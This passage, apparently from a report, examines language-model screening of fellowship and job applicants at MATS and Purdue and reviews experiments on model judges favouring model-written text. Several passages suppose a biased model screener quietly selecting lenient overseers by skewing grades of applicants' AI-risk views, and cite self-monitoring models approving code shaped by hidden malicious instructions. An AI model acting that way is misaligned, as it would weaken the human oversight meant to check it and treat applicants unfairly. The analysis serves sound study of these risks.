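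The ratings that mentors give fellows during the programme come closer to what MATS wants to know. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict these ratings from applications in three earlier cohorts. R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application features account for, was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26. The page summarises this as less than a quarter, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because each cohort supplied only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few people, a handful of irrelevant features would produce an R² of around 0.1 by luck, so the lowest figure is no better than chance.

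All these fellows joined before MATS introduced the model screen, so the weak predictions reflect how little a person or a model can learn from an application. A bias could therefore affect which applicants are selected with little visible loss in the quality of the fellows.

MATS has already had such an experience with a conventional coding test. In three cohorts, applicants with higher test scores were more likely to be admitted (AUC 0.70 to 0.78), but among those admitted, the scores were unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Selecting on the test would itself weaken that relation, so the test may be more useful than this result suggests. Still, the programme relied on it for several rounds before anyone compared the scores with the ratings.

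MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* comes closest to directly comparing model and human graders. A language model read the old applications of fellows from two earlier cohorts and counted the skills in which each fellow was familiar, practised or expert. Those counts predicted performance with an R² of about 0.05 in one cohort and 0.06 in the other, little better than three random numbers would. Scores from the earlier, human-graded review gave 0.16 and 0.18. MATS calls the comparison unfair to the model, because the full 2026 rubric turns such counts into richer grades and nobody had run it on the old applications. The objection is fair, but it leaves MATS with no evidence that the full rubric predicts performance better than human reviewers did.

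The 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the analysis appeared. Their ratings will help, but they will cover only people who were admitted and may not reliably show changes in outlook. In past cohorts, a fellow's score for "mission alignment" correlated with the other three scores, as if each mentor had formed one general impression, so a cohort with unusual views about AI risk could still receive normal ratings.

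MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found no dramatic change in outcomes by gender after the switch to central review. The data on race were too sparse to support a conclusion.

### Selection on views about AI risk

The score for agreeing with MATS's reference order of AI risks runs from 0 to 100. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the share of applicants whom mentors ranked rose with this score, from 3.8% (17 people) in the lowest fifth through 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% to 15.1% (64 people) in the highest.

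Agreement with the reference order predicted selection better (AUC 0.65) than the number of types of AI safety activity an applicant reported (AUC 0.53). That number was a crude measure of previous involvement in the field, since it counted an online course and a year of research equally.

MATS is open about wanting this. It explains in its advice to applicants that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it looks for people committed to that goal and not just to a career in AI. Mentors appear to share the preference. Among empirical applicants who had reached the third stage, the AUC of the agreement score was still 0.61. But people who have read a lot about AI safety are more likely to know the expected order and may also write better research proposals, so this need not mean that anyone rejected an applicant for holding the wrong opinion.

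The analysis recommends keeping the question as an effective screen that is easy to run, and cites a memo in favour of filtering more strictly on outlook. But an applicant who disagrees with the reference order for well-argued reasons gets the same score as one who has never thought about it, so a workforce chosen this way may be committed to safety and still share a blind spot.

The same question would give a biased screener precise information about applicants' opinions on AI. Most models that judge job applicants would have to infer these opinions from hints, but this application contains a number for each person's views and, for most applicants, a written explanation. Anyone who wanted less worried overseers could change the reference order, for instance by placing misuse by criminals above the loss of human control. A biased model could instead leave the order alone and give slightly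 lower grades to explanations it disfavoured, which would be much harder to detect. The analysis contains no sign that either happened.

### Applications written with AI

MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants it could check, or 37%. The most widely answered question asked people to explain their ranking of AI risks. Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose explanation it classified as human-written. The flagged group also averaged a lower composite score, 1.47 against 1.69.

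If self-preference led the model judge to score machine-written text higher, applicants who used AI should have had higher composites, not lower ones. But the two groups probably differed in other ways. Weaker or less interested applicants may have been more likely to have AI write for them. Pangram also makes mistakes, particularly with people who write English as a second language and use AI only for editing. And self-preference means a model's preference for its own text, but neither the grader nor the models that applicants used are known. The judge may have had some self-preference that these differences outweighed. Only an experiment that gives a judge the same content in different wording, as some résumé studies do, can isolate it.

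Results from a separate test of research judgement, in which applicants assessed a fictional research scenario, suggest the opposite. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools, whose average score of 64.2 almost matched the 64.4 of the best honest group. Mentors ranked three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 people in that best group. On scores alone, the flagged applicants would have looked like some of the strongest in the round. They mostly failed because somebody noticed the misuse and mentors took the warning seriously.

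MATS's rules also complicate the comparison, because if reviewers knew of a ban on language models, a flagged answer would count against an applicant even if it was well written. By November 2026, MATS's page for the cohort barred applicants from using language models to write any part of an application without explicit permission, and warned that MATS might disqualify those who did. The rule may have been less clear when these people applied, since the May analysis had called for a more explicit policy.

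### A screen for undergraduate researchers

Purdue University used a model in a similar way for its undergraduate summer research programme, and published much more about the process. The programme has no particular connection with AI oversight, but its staff faced the same shortage of time. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) report that about 3,000 people applied for 2026, and that some 1,200 of them met the basic requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then graded these 1,200 applicants' personal statements in 4.6 hours, for a total of $25.

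The rubric allowed up to three points for each of six qualities, such as initiative and problem-solving. The staff first gave the model a few statements that the programme's coordinator had scored, and adjusted the instructions until its grades matched the coordinator's. They also replaced vague phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with descriptions of behaviour that a reader could verify, and required the model to support every grade with a quotation from the statement. Aggarwal and colleagues considered the quotations the most useful feature, because the coordinator could check a grade without rereading the whole statement.

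Officially, the model only advised the coordinator, who received every statement with its grades and made the shortlist. But the coordinator's review took about four hours, or 12 seconds for each statement of 500 to 2,000 words, which is too little time to form an independent view of an essay. The coordinator worked through the applicants in order of their scores, so the model's grades probably decided who got serious attention.

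The programme did not formally compare the model's grades with human ones, but it did compare GPT-5.2's grades with those of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. On average, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 rated at 13 or more out of 18, and by four points or more for statements it rated below 10. The models therefore disagreed most about the lowest-ranked applicants, whom the coordinator reached last.

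## Experiments on whether models prefer their own writing

Many MATS applicants seem to have used a language model to write part of their application, which a model then graded. If models favour their own writing, applicants' choice of writing software could affect who gets into the field. Researchers have looked for self-preference since 2023, but mostly in summaries, exam answers and advertisements rather than applications for fellowships or jobs.

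### Measuring self-preference

A typical experiment shows a judge two texts, one of which it wrote itself, and records how often it picks its own. That share is the judge's win rate for its own text. Since a good writer deserves to win often, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as a difference:

bias = judge's win rate for its own text − win rate that the text deserves

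Suppose a model's answers are better than a rival's on 70 questions out of 100. A perfect judge would choose the model's answers 70 times. If the model is the judge and also chooses its own answers 70 times, its bias is zero, even though it seems to favour itself heavily.

Random judging errors can also produce a measured bias when authorship has no effect on the judge's choices. Suppose the same model picks the worse answer a fifth of the time by accident. It now chooses its own answers 62 times (56 correctly and 6 by mistake), so its measured bias is −8 points. A weak writer whose answers are better only 30 times, and who makes mistakes at the same rate, would choose its own 38 times (24 correctly and 14 by mistake), for a bias of +8.

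In an example from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whether a model appears to favor its own answers depends on which judge it is compared with. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose its own answers over those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen appears slightly biased toward its own answers when compared with Llama. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, more often than Qwen did.

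The deserved win rate is easy to establish in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. For a personal statement or a research plan, someone has to judge which text is better. Human graders are expensive and often disagree, so most of these studies use other models as graders. The panel in *Beyond the Surface* agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sample comparisons. That is respectable, but the panel's errors could still be larger than many of the biases under study.

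A panel also can't cancel out a bias that all its members share. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three recent models rate how wordy other models' answers were. The model ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The study didn't test judgments of quality, but it suggests that model judges can agree with one another for reasons that people don't share.

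### Recognition or familiarity

Zheng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as finding that model judges were influenced by the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge had written them.

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They tested three models on summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at telling its own summaries from others, the more it favoured them. The idea was alarming for AI safety because a model that can recognise its own work might also be lenient towards a copy of itself. Later work has weakened the premise that models can recognise their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites two studies that found no consistent ability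 to do so among ten models.

Later in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, word by word. They found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. A model's own writing is nearly always unsurprising to it, so the model would score it highly even without recognising it as its own.

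### What better controls left over

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Strong models preferred their own answers more than weak ones did, mostly because those answers were right. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own solutions with another model's on mathematics problems that only one of the two had solved. When it chose its own solution, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time.

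That second figure could reflect repeated errors instead of self-preference, since a model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make it again while grading. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Any preference that remains after the swap can't be self-preference, because the judge's own answer is no longer in the comparison.

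Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this control. On the news summaries that had suggested self-recognition, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 instead favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 percentage points. Some larger models still showed self-preference beyond the control, such as an excess of 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge questions. However, nearly all the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and another model decided which summaries were inferior.

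Newer models vary widely in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, then paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with the similarly scored ones, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero. The results ranged from −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan.

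The baseline is a limited control because it measures how firmly a judge chooses between other models' answers, but not whether other judges like LongCat's answers as much as LongCat does. If they do, some of those 31 points reflect a style that judges generally like rather than LongCat's preference for its own writing.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points, but the other judges often rated the same selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each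 judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they also dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

The selections still differed enough between models that a simple statistical classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Either the judges did not detect these differences or the differences did not affect their scores. The result is consistent with the view that self-preference, where it exists, depends mainly on wording, though choosing story ideas is very different from writing an application.

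### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether models favour things described by a model over the same things described by a person. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the sellers' descriptions, the papers' own abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote competing versions, and the same five made the choices, seeing each pair in both orders.

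The models wrote product descriptions from a plain list of features taken from the seller's description. They wrote abstracts from the rest of the paper and were asked to match the original's length, because their abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long. They wrote film summaries from only the title and year, so these could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the prompts, which asked models to choose between items rather than between their descriptions. One prompt had the model advise a client on which of two products to pick, even if the two were practically identical. Another asked which of two papers belonged in a literature review. A model that consistently picks the item with the model-written description is treating prose style as evidence about the item, much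 as a screening model might treat an applicant's prose as evidence about the applicant.

The researchers also hired 13 assistants, six for each type of item, to choose without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models picked the item with the model-written text:

| Items | Text written by | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
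| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people preferred the AI-written text as the upper limit on how much of the models' preference real quality could explain. This is persuasive for products, where people mostly preferred the sellers' descriptions and the models mostly preferred the AI-written ones, so the models were responding to something these people didn't value. For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's versions, so quality as people see it could explain much of the models' preference. The models' rate was still 17 percentage points higher than the human rate for papers and 12 points higher for films. For films with GPT-3.5's summaries, there was no gap.

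The comparison has weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it preliminary. Six people are a small sample, however many choices each makes, and they were neither shoppers nor scientists compiling a review. They could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The models may also detect real signs of quality that people miss.

In a published letter, Yu et al. raised the possibility that models simply communicate well. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count as bias only the amount by which models prefer model-written text more than humans do. They add that if such text is merely more effective at persuading other models, people who do their own writing still lose out. This second point is right about the harm, but it doesn't establish why models prefer the text.

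### A shared taste

The same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, so the data can also show whether each model preferred its own text to other models'. Żatuchin reconstructed the results from 21,828 valid choices and separated three effects: how attractive each writer's text was to the judges overall, how much each judge liked model-written text in general, and any remaining preference a judge had for its own text.

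The remaining extra preference for a judge's own text was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. It was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, none of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an overall effect of five points, but an effect of two or three remains possible. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

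Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects the company's business. The underlying counts are public, so anyone can check the calculation. A greater limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

A judge may also prefer answers from related models, though less strongly than its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of openly available models and never let a judge score its own output. According to Żatuchin's summary, judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Laurito's data showed no such effect in the only related pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one pair is too few to settle the question.

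The order in which the options are shown adds a lot of noise to all these figures. In Laurito's experiments, GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, and Llama chose the first product just as often. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favoring either text, but the combined result still understates real preferences. If a judge automatically picks the first text in 80% of comparisons, and picks the model-written one in 90% of the rest, it will choose the model-written text only 58% of the time overall (half of 80, plus 90% of 20).

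The order in which texts are presented can make a model appear to dislike its own writing. Llama chose its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, but Żatuchin found that order had decided 72% of those comparisons, compared with 26% when Llama judged other models' descriptions. When the result was the same in both orders, Llama chose its own text 83% of the time, about as often as it chose other models' text.

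### The effect of knowing the author

The experiments so far gave the judges no information about who wrote each text. Two other kinds of experiment did, one by stating an author and the other by leaving the judge's own work in the conversation.

Khullar and colleagues, who were based at MATS and Anthropic, had ten models write computer code or carry out tasks such as handling email, then rate the result for correctness or risk. In one version, the rating request came next in the same conversation, so the work appeared as the model's own earlier output. In the other, the same work appeared in a new conversation as material from a user.

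Models were more lenient in the first version. In one test, they became five times as likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions hidden in the files. In another, the AUC for distinguishing working code from faulty code fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply that contained it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The effect was much weaker when another model had done the work, and telling a model that it was the author did not produce the effect.

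This bias is a serious problem for models that monitor themselves, but it applies to little of the selection process. A fellowship's model reads each application in a new conversation, even if the applicant drafted it with the same model. The bias could appear later, if a coordinator has a model draw up a shortlist and then asks in the same conversation whether the shortlist is fair.

Stated authorship has had inconsistent effects. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled them, sometimes falsely, as either the judge's own or another model's. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points out of seven, regardless of who had made them. The same models also changed their scores for research proposals when the label changed.

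Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found nearly the reverse. They had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, nine with a stated source and one without, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Three of the models agreed less with a statement when told they had written it, while o3-mini agreed slightly more.

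One study measured quality scores and the other measured agreement with an opinion, and they used different models. Together with the null result from Khullar and colleagues, their results suggest that a statement of authorship can raise or lower a judge's ratings, so each programme would need to test its own model and task.

Germani and Spitale's results for human authors are more relevant to hiring. All four models agreed less with a statement when told it came from "a person from China". For DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, the drop was about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person", and at 0% when the author was described as being from China. Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should not hold that view.

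Applications for work on AI policy often include opinions on international politics alongside the applicant's name, nationality and former employers. A model that judges an opinion partly by who holds it could mark down applicants whose views don't match their background, though agreeing with a political statement is not the same as making a hiring decision.

### What each explanation implies for judging people

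The explanations for self-preference lead to different predictions about which applicants a model judge would favour:

| Explanation | Applicants who would gain | What would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | Those who wrote with the model that screens them | Screening with a different model |
| The judge favours a familiar style | Those whose prose reads like model output, whichever model they used | Rewriting every application in one style |
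| The text is better | Those with clearer applications, however they produced them | Judging something other than the text |
| The judge favours longer text | Those who write more | Holding everyone to the same length |
| The judge favours a position | Those who happen to come first, or second, in a pair | Running each pair in both orders |

Familiar style is the best-supported explanation, at least for the preference that models share. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rewrite pairs of answers in a single style, the measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. If style is the main cause, switching to another company's model would do little to help an applicant who writes without AI. If models instead favour text they recognise as their own, the advantage would be narrower, limited to applicants who use the same model as the programme. Xu and colleagues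 reported self-preference in some leading models in a résumé experiment, so this narrower effect may still matter in hiring.

A preference for model-like prose could also filter applicants by their views on AI. People who distrust AI systems may be less willing to let one write their application, and some of them will want to work in oversight because of that distrust. A judge that scored unaided prose lower would then admit fewer sceptics without detecting anyone's opinions. None of these experiments measured whether writing habits and views about AI are correlated.

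A judge could correctly rank applications by how well they are written and still rank the applicants wrongly. An application is supposed to be evidence about the person who wrote it, but a model can improve the text without making the applicant more qualified. This problem did not arise in Laurito's comparison, because both descriptions were of the same product.

Position effects matter little where a model grades applications one at a time against a rubric, as at MATS and Purdue. Length could matter more, since Purdue's personal statements ran from 500 to 2,000 words. All of these effects would probably be smaller for people than for products, because applicants also differ in experience, skills and references, while advertisements for the same product differ only in wording.

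## A résumé experiment on models that screen their own writing

Many job applicants now polish their résumés with a language model, and many employers screen them with one, so Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for self-preference in job applications in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They ran a correspondence experiment, which submits applications that differ in only one feature and compares the outcomes. They varied who had written the short summary at the top of a résumé.

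### Two summaries of one career

The researchers began with 2,484 anonymous résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers in 24 occupational categories, including teachers, chefs, consultants and engineers, had written them before language models came into wide use. The researchers removed those without a usable summary, which left 2,245.

A model then received each résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The jobs, dates and qualifications stayed the same. Nine models did this, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Meta's Llama.

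The same model then judged the summaries. It received the human summary and its own, in random order, and had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which candidate's résumé was stronger. The prompt left out the rest of the résumé and described no particular job. In a second set of comparisons, three of the models chose between their own summaries and another model's.

Both summaries described the same person, so a judge had no good reason to think one candidate stronger. But the summaries didn't always contain the same facts. In the published samples, the models included degrees, languages and customer satisfaction scores from the résumé, while people often wrote about what they hoped to do next. A judge that saw only the summaries could therefore learn more about the candidate from the model's version.

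### A gap of 67 to 82 points

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, puts self-preference against human writing at 67% to 82%. It is easy to take this for the share of comparisons that the judge's own summary won, but it is the difference between two shares:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary − share in which it chose the human one

The two shares add up to 100%, so a self-preference of 82% means the judge chose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about nine times. At 67%, it chose its own about 83 times in 100.

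Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. To allow for differences in quality, the researchers used a regression that predicted each choice from measurable features of the two summaries, such as length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The regression also gave a coefficient, β, for the judge having written the summary. It converts into the gap that should remain between two summaries with identical measured features:

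adjusted self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 82%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a more realistic use of AI, in which the model only polished the applicant's own summary and had instructions to add and remove nothing. Their coefficients convert to these adjusted gaps, in percentage points:

| Judge | Model wrote a new summary | Model polished the human summary |
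|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The published range covers only the six larger models. Their preference shrank but remained large when they polished existing summaries, and extra facts from the résumé can't explain much of the remaining preference. This is the study's best evidence that wording alone can sway a judge. But the models did not always follow the instruction to add nothing. In one sample, the smallest Llama credited a customer service worker with "driving business growth", a claim that was not in the original.

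The headline figures have changed between versions. The first version, from August 2025, reported 68% to 88%, and the conference abstract from that October reported 68% to 92%. The lower figure has hardly changed, and the conclusion is the same.

### How good the quality control was

The regression can adjust only for measured features such as word count and tone, which are poor guides to whether a summary makes a convincing case. Length is also a problem, because the human summaries ran from three to 1,216 words and about half fell outside the range set for the models. The regression corrects for length, but it has to estimate how a judge would choose between summaries of equal length from many pairs whose lengths differed greatly.

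As another check, the researchers paid 18 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, to each compare 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the human one. Differences in quality can't easily explain this, but only three people rated each type of comparison, and their task differed from the models'. The raters could open the original résumé and picked the summary that represented it better, whereas the models picked the stronger candidate from the summaries alone.

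A more basic gap in the design is that no judge had to choose between a human summary and one by a different model. Every comparison with human writing used the judge's own summary, so the 67% to 82% could come from a preference for model prose in general rather than for the judge's own.

### Preference over other models' writing

The comparisons between models help to separate the two. Each figure is the judge's preference for its own summaries over the rival's, in percentage points, with negative numbers where it preferred the rival's:

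| Judge | Rival | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 |

DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's. If two judges agree about whose summaries are better, one will get a positive figure and the other an equally negative one. Averaging the two figures cancels this shared opinion and leaves the self-preference. After adjustment, the average is about 9 points for DeepSeek and Llama, 1 for GPT-4o and Llama, and −3 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Before adjustment, the averages are 31, 23 and −6, so the estimates of self-preference between models depend heavily on whether the adjustment is right.

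Results for the polished summaries were similar. GPT-4o preferred both rivals' versions to its own, and each rival also preferred its own version to GPT-4o's. There were too few human ratings of these pairs to estimate self-preference precisely. Llama's estimated self-preference against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

On this evidence, an applicant to a programme that screens with GPT-4o would have gained a great deal in 2024 by using a capable model, but little or nothing more by choosing GPT-4o in particular. This fits Żatuchin's finding, from product descriptions, that models share a preference for model-written text.

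### From pairs to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. For each of the 24 occupations, they drew five candidates at random and entered each one twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. They shuffled the ten entries and asked the judge to choose four, in order of preference. They repeated this 30 times per occupation. An unbiased judge would pick two entries of each kind on average.

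All three judges favored candidates whose summaries they had written. On average across the judges, these candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

"More likely" could refer to a ratio or a difference between two selection rates. As a ratio, 60% would mean that the average shortlist held about 2.5 entries by the model and 1.5 by people, or selection rates of 49% and 31%. As a difference, which is how the paper uses the phrase elsewhere, it would mean about 3.5 entries by the model and 0.5 by people, or rates of 70% and 10%. The ratio implies a smaller effect, so it is the safer reading to apply to other settings.

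The figure applies to a pool in which the judge's own model wrote half the entries and no other model wrote any. Every candidate competed against a copy of themselves, which never happens in real hiring, and four in ten got through. The researchers did not adjust for quality at this stage, reasoning that both entries described the same career, so the figure includes any advantage from clearer or fuller writing.

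An applicant's chance of selection also depends on how many others use the judge's model. Suppose the ratio of 1.6 holds and 40% of applicants still get through, but 90% of them now use the model. Users' chance of selection falls from 49% to 42%, barely above the average, while everyone else's falls from 31% to 26%. As more applicants use the model, its users have less of an advantage over the average applicant, and those who don't use it fall further below the average.

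### An instruction and a vote

The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés, and to attend only to the quality of the content. The other was a majority vote among three models: the original judge and the two smallest Llamas, which had shown little self-preference. The table gives the adjusted preference over human writing, in percentage points:

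| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), reports that these strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did, but the instruction did so only for Llama. It cut the bias by about a quarter for GPT-4o and a sixth for DeepSeek. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but a programme that relied on it could still have a judge that chose model-written summaries four times out of five.

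The vote is probably less effective than it looks. Suppose the two small models chose at random. Half the time they would agree and decide the result by chance, and half the time they would split and leave the decision to the original judge. That alone would halve the bias, from 82 points to 41 in GPT-4o's case, but it would also halve the judge's ability to tell strong candidates from weak ones. The smallest Llama may have been close to random, since the measured features explained almost none of its choices. The published results include the fall in bias but not whether the panel still found the best candidates.

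A vote among several capable models would avoid this weakness, but it would not remove a taste for model-written prose that they all shared.

### Newer models and fuller applications

A real screener usually sees more than a summary. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used newer models and the same public collection of résumés in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10, first from the letter alone and then from the letter and CV together.

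When the judges saw only the letter, candidates whose letters were written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judges' favourite writer, scored 0.45 points higher than candidates with the average writer. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest such advantage was 0.12 points. The better-matched half of the candidates scored 2.12 points above the other half, so once the judges had the CV, the choice of writing software mattered little compared with the candidate's background.

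Self-preference was also small once the judges saw the CV. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own letters no higher than its average for all writers. The margin in favour of a judge's own letters was 0.14 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of this again reflected shared opinion, because the nine judges as a group also favored letters by Gemini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Subtracting the group's average preference for each writer leaves about 0.12 points for DeepSeek, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini.

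Small differences can still change which candidates rank in the top half. In the worst case that Pagan and colleagues found, the 25 stronger candidates for a job wrote their résumés with a small Llama model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top half as a result. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, even when everyone used the same model.

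No person wrote any of these letters, so the study can't show whether newer judges still mark down human writing as heavily as the older ones did. It does suggest that Xu and colleagues' figures would be much smaller if the judge saw the whole application, though the change is hard to predict for any one model. Adding the CV moved Gemini 3.5 Flash from the judge most affected by the choice of writer to the least affected, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more affected.

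### A safety team that screens with the model it studies

Suppose a team that tests a company's model also uses that model to screen applicants. If Xu and colleagues' result carried over, the screen would favour people who had drafted their applications with the model and, to a lesser extent, people who had used a similar one. Some of them might be good choices, since someone who works with a model every day may know its faults, but others would have an advantage only because of which model they subscribed to.

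The bias would do more damage where a programme forbids AI writing, as MATS now does. Applicants who followed the rule would score lower than those who broke it without getting caught, which is a poor way to choose people who may have to report findings their employer would rather not hear.

A model that favours applicants who write with it may only slightly increase the share of lenient overseers. If half of all applicants use the model, and 60% of users would be lenient towards it compared with 50% of the rest, the pool is 55% lenient. If users are 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted, the shortlist is 56% lenient. Even if 70% of users and 30% of the rest were lenient, the lenient share would rise only from 50% to about 55%. On the larger reading of the simulation, with selection rates of 70% for users and 10% for the rest, it would reach 65%. Screening applicants by what they say about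 AI would be a more effective way for a model to select lenient overseers than looking for its own style in their prose.

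## Audits of résumé screening and of the people who rely on it

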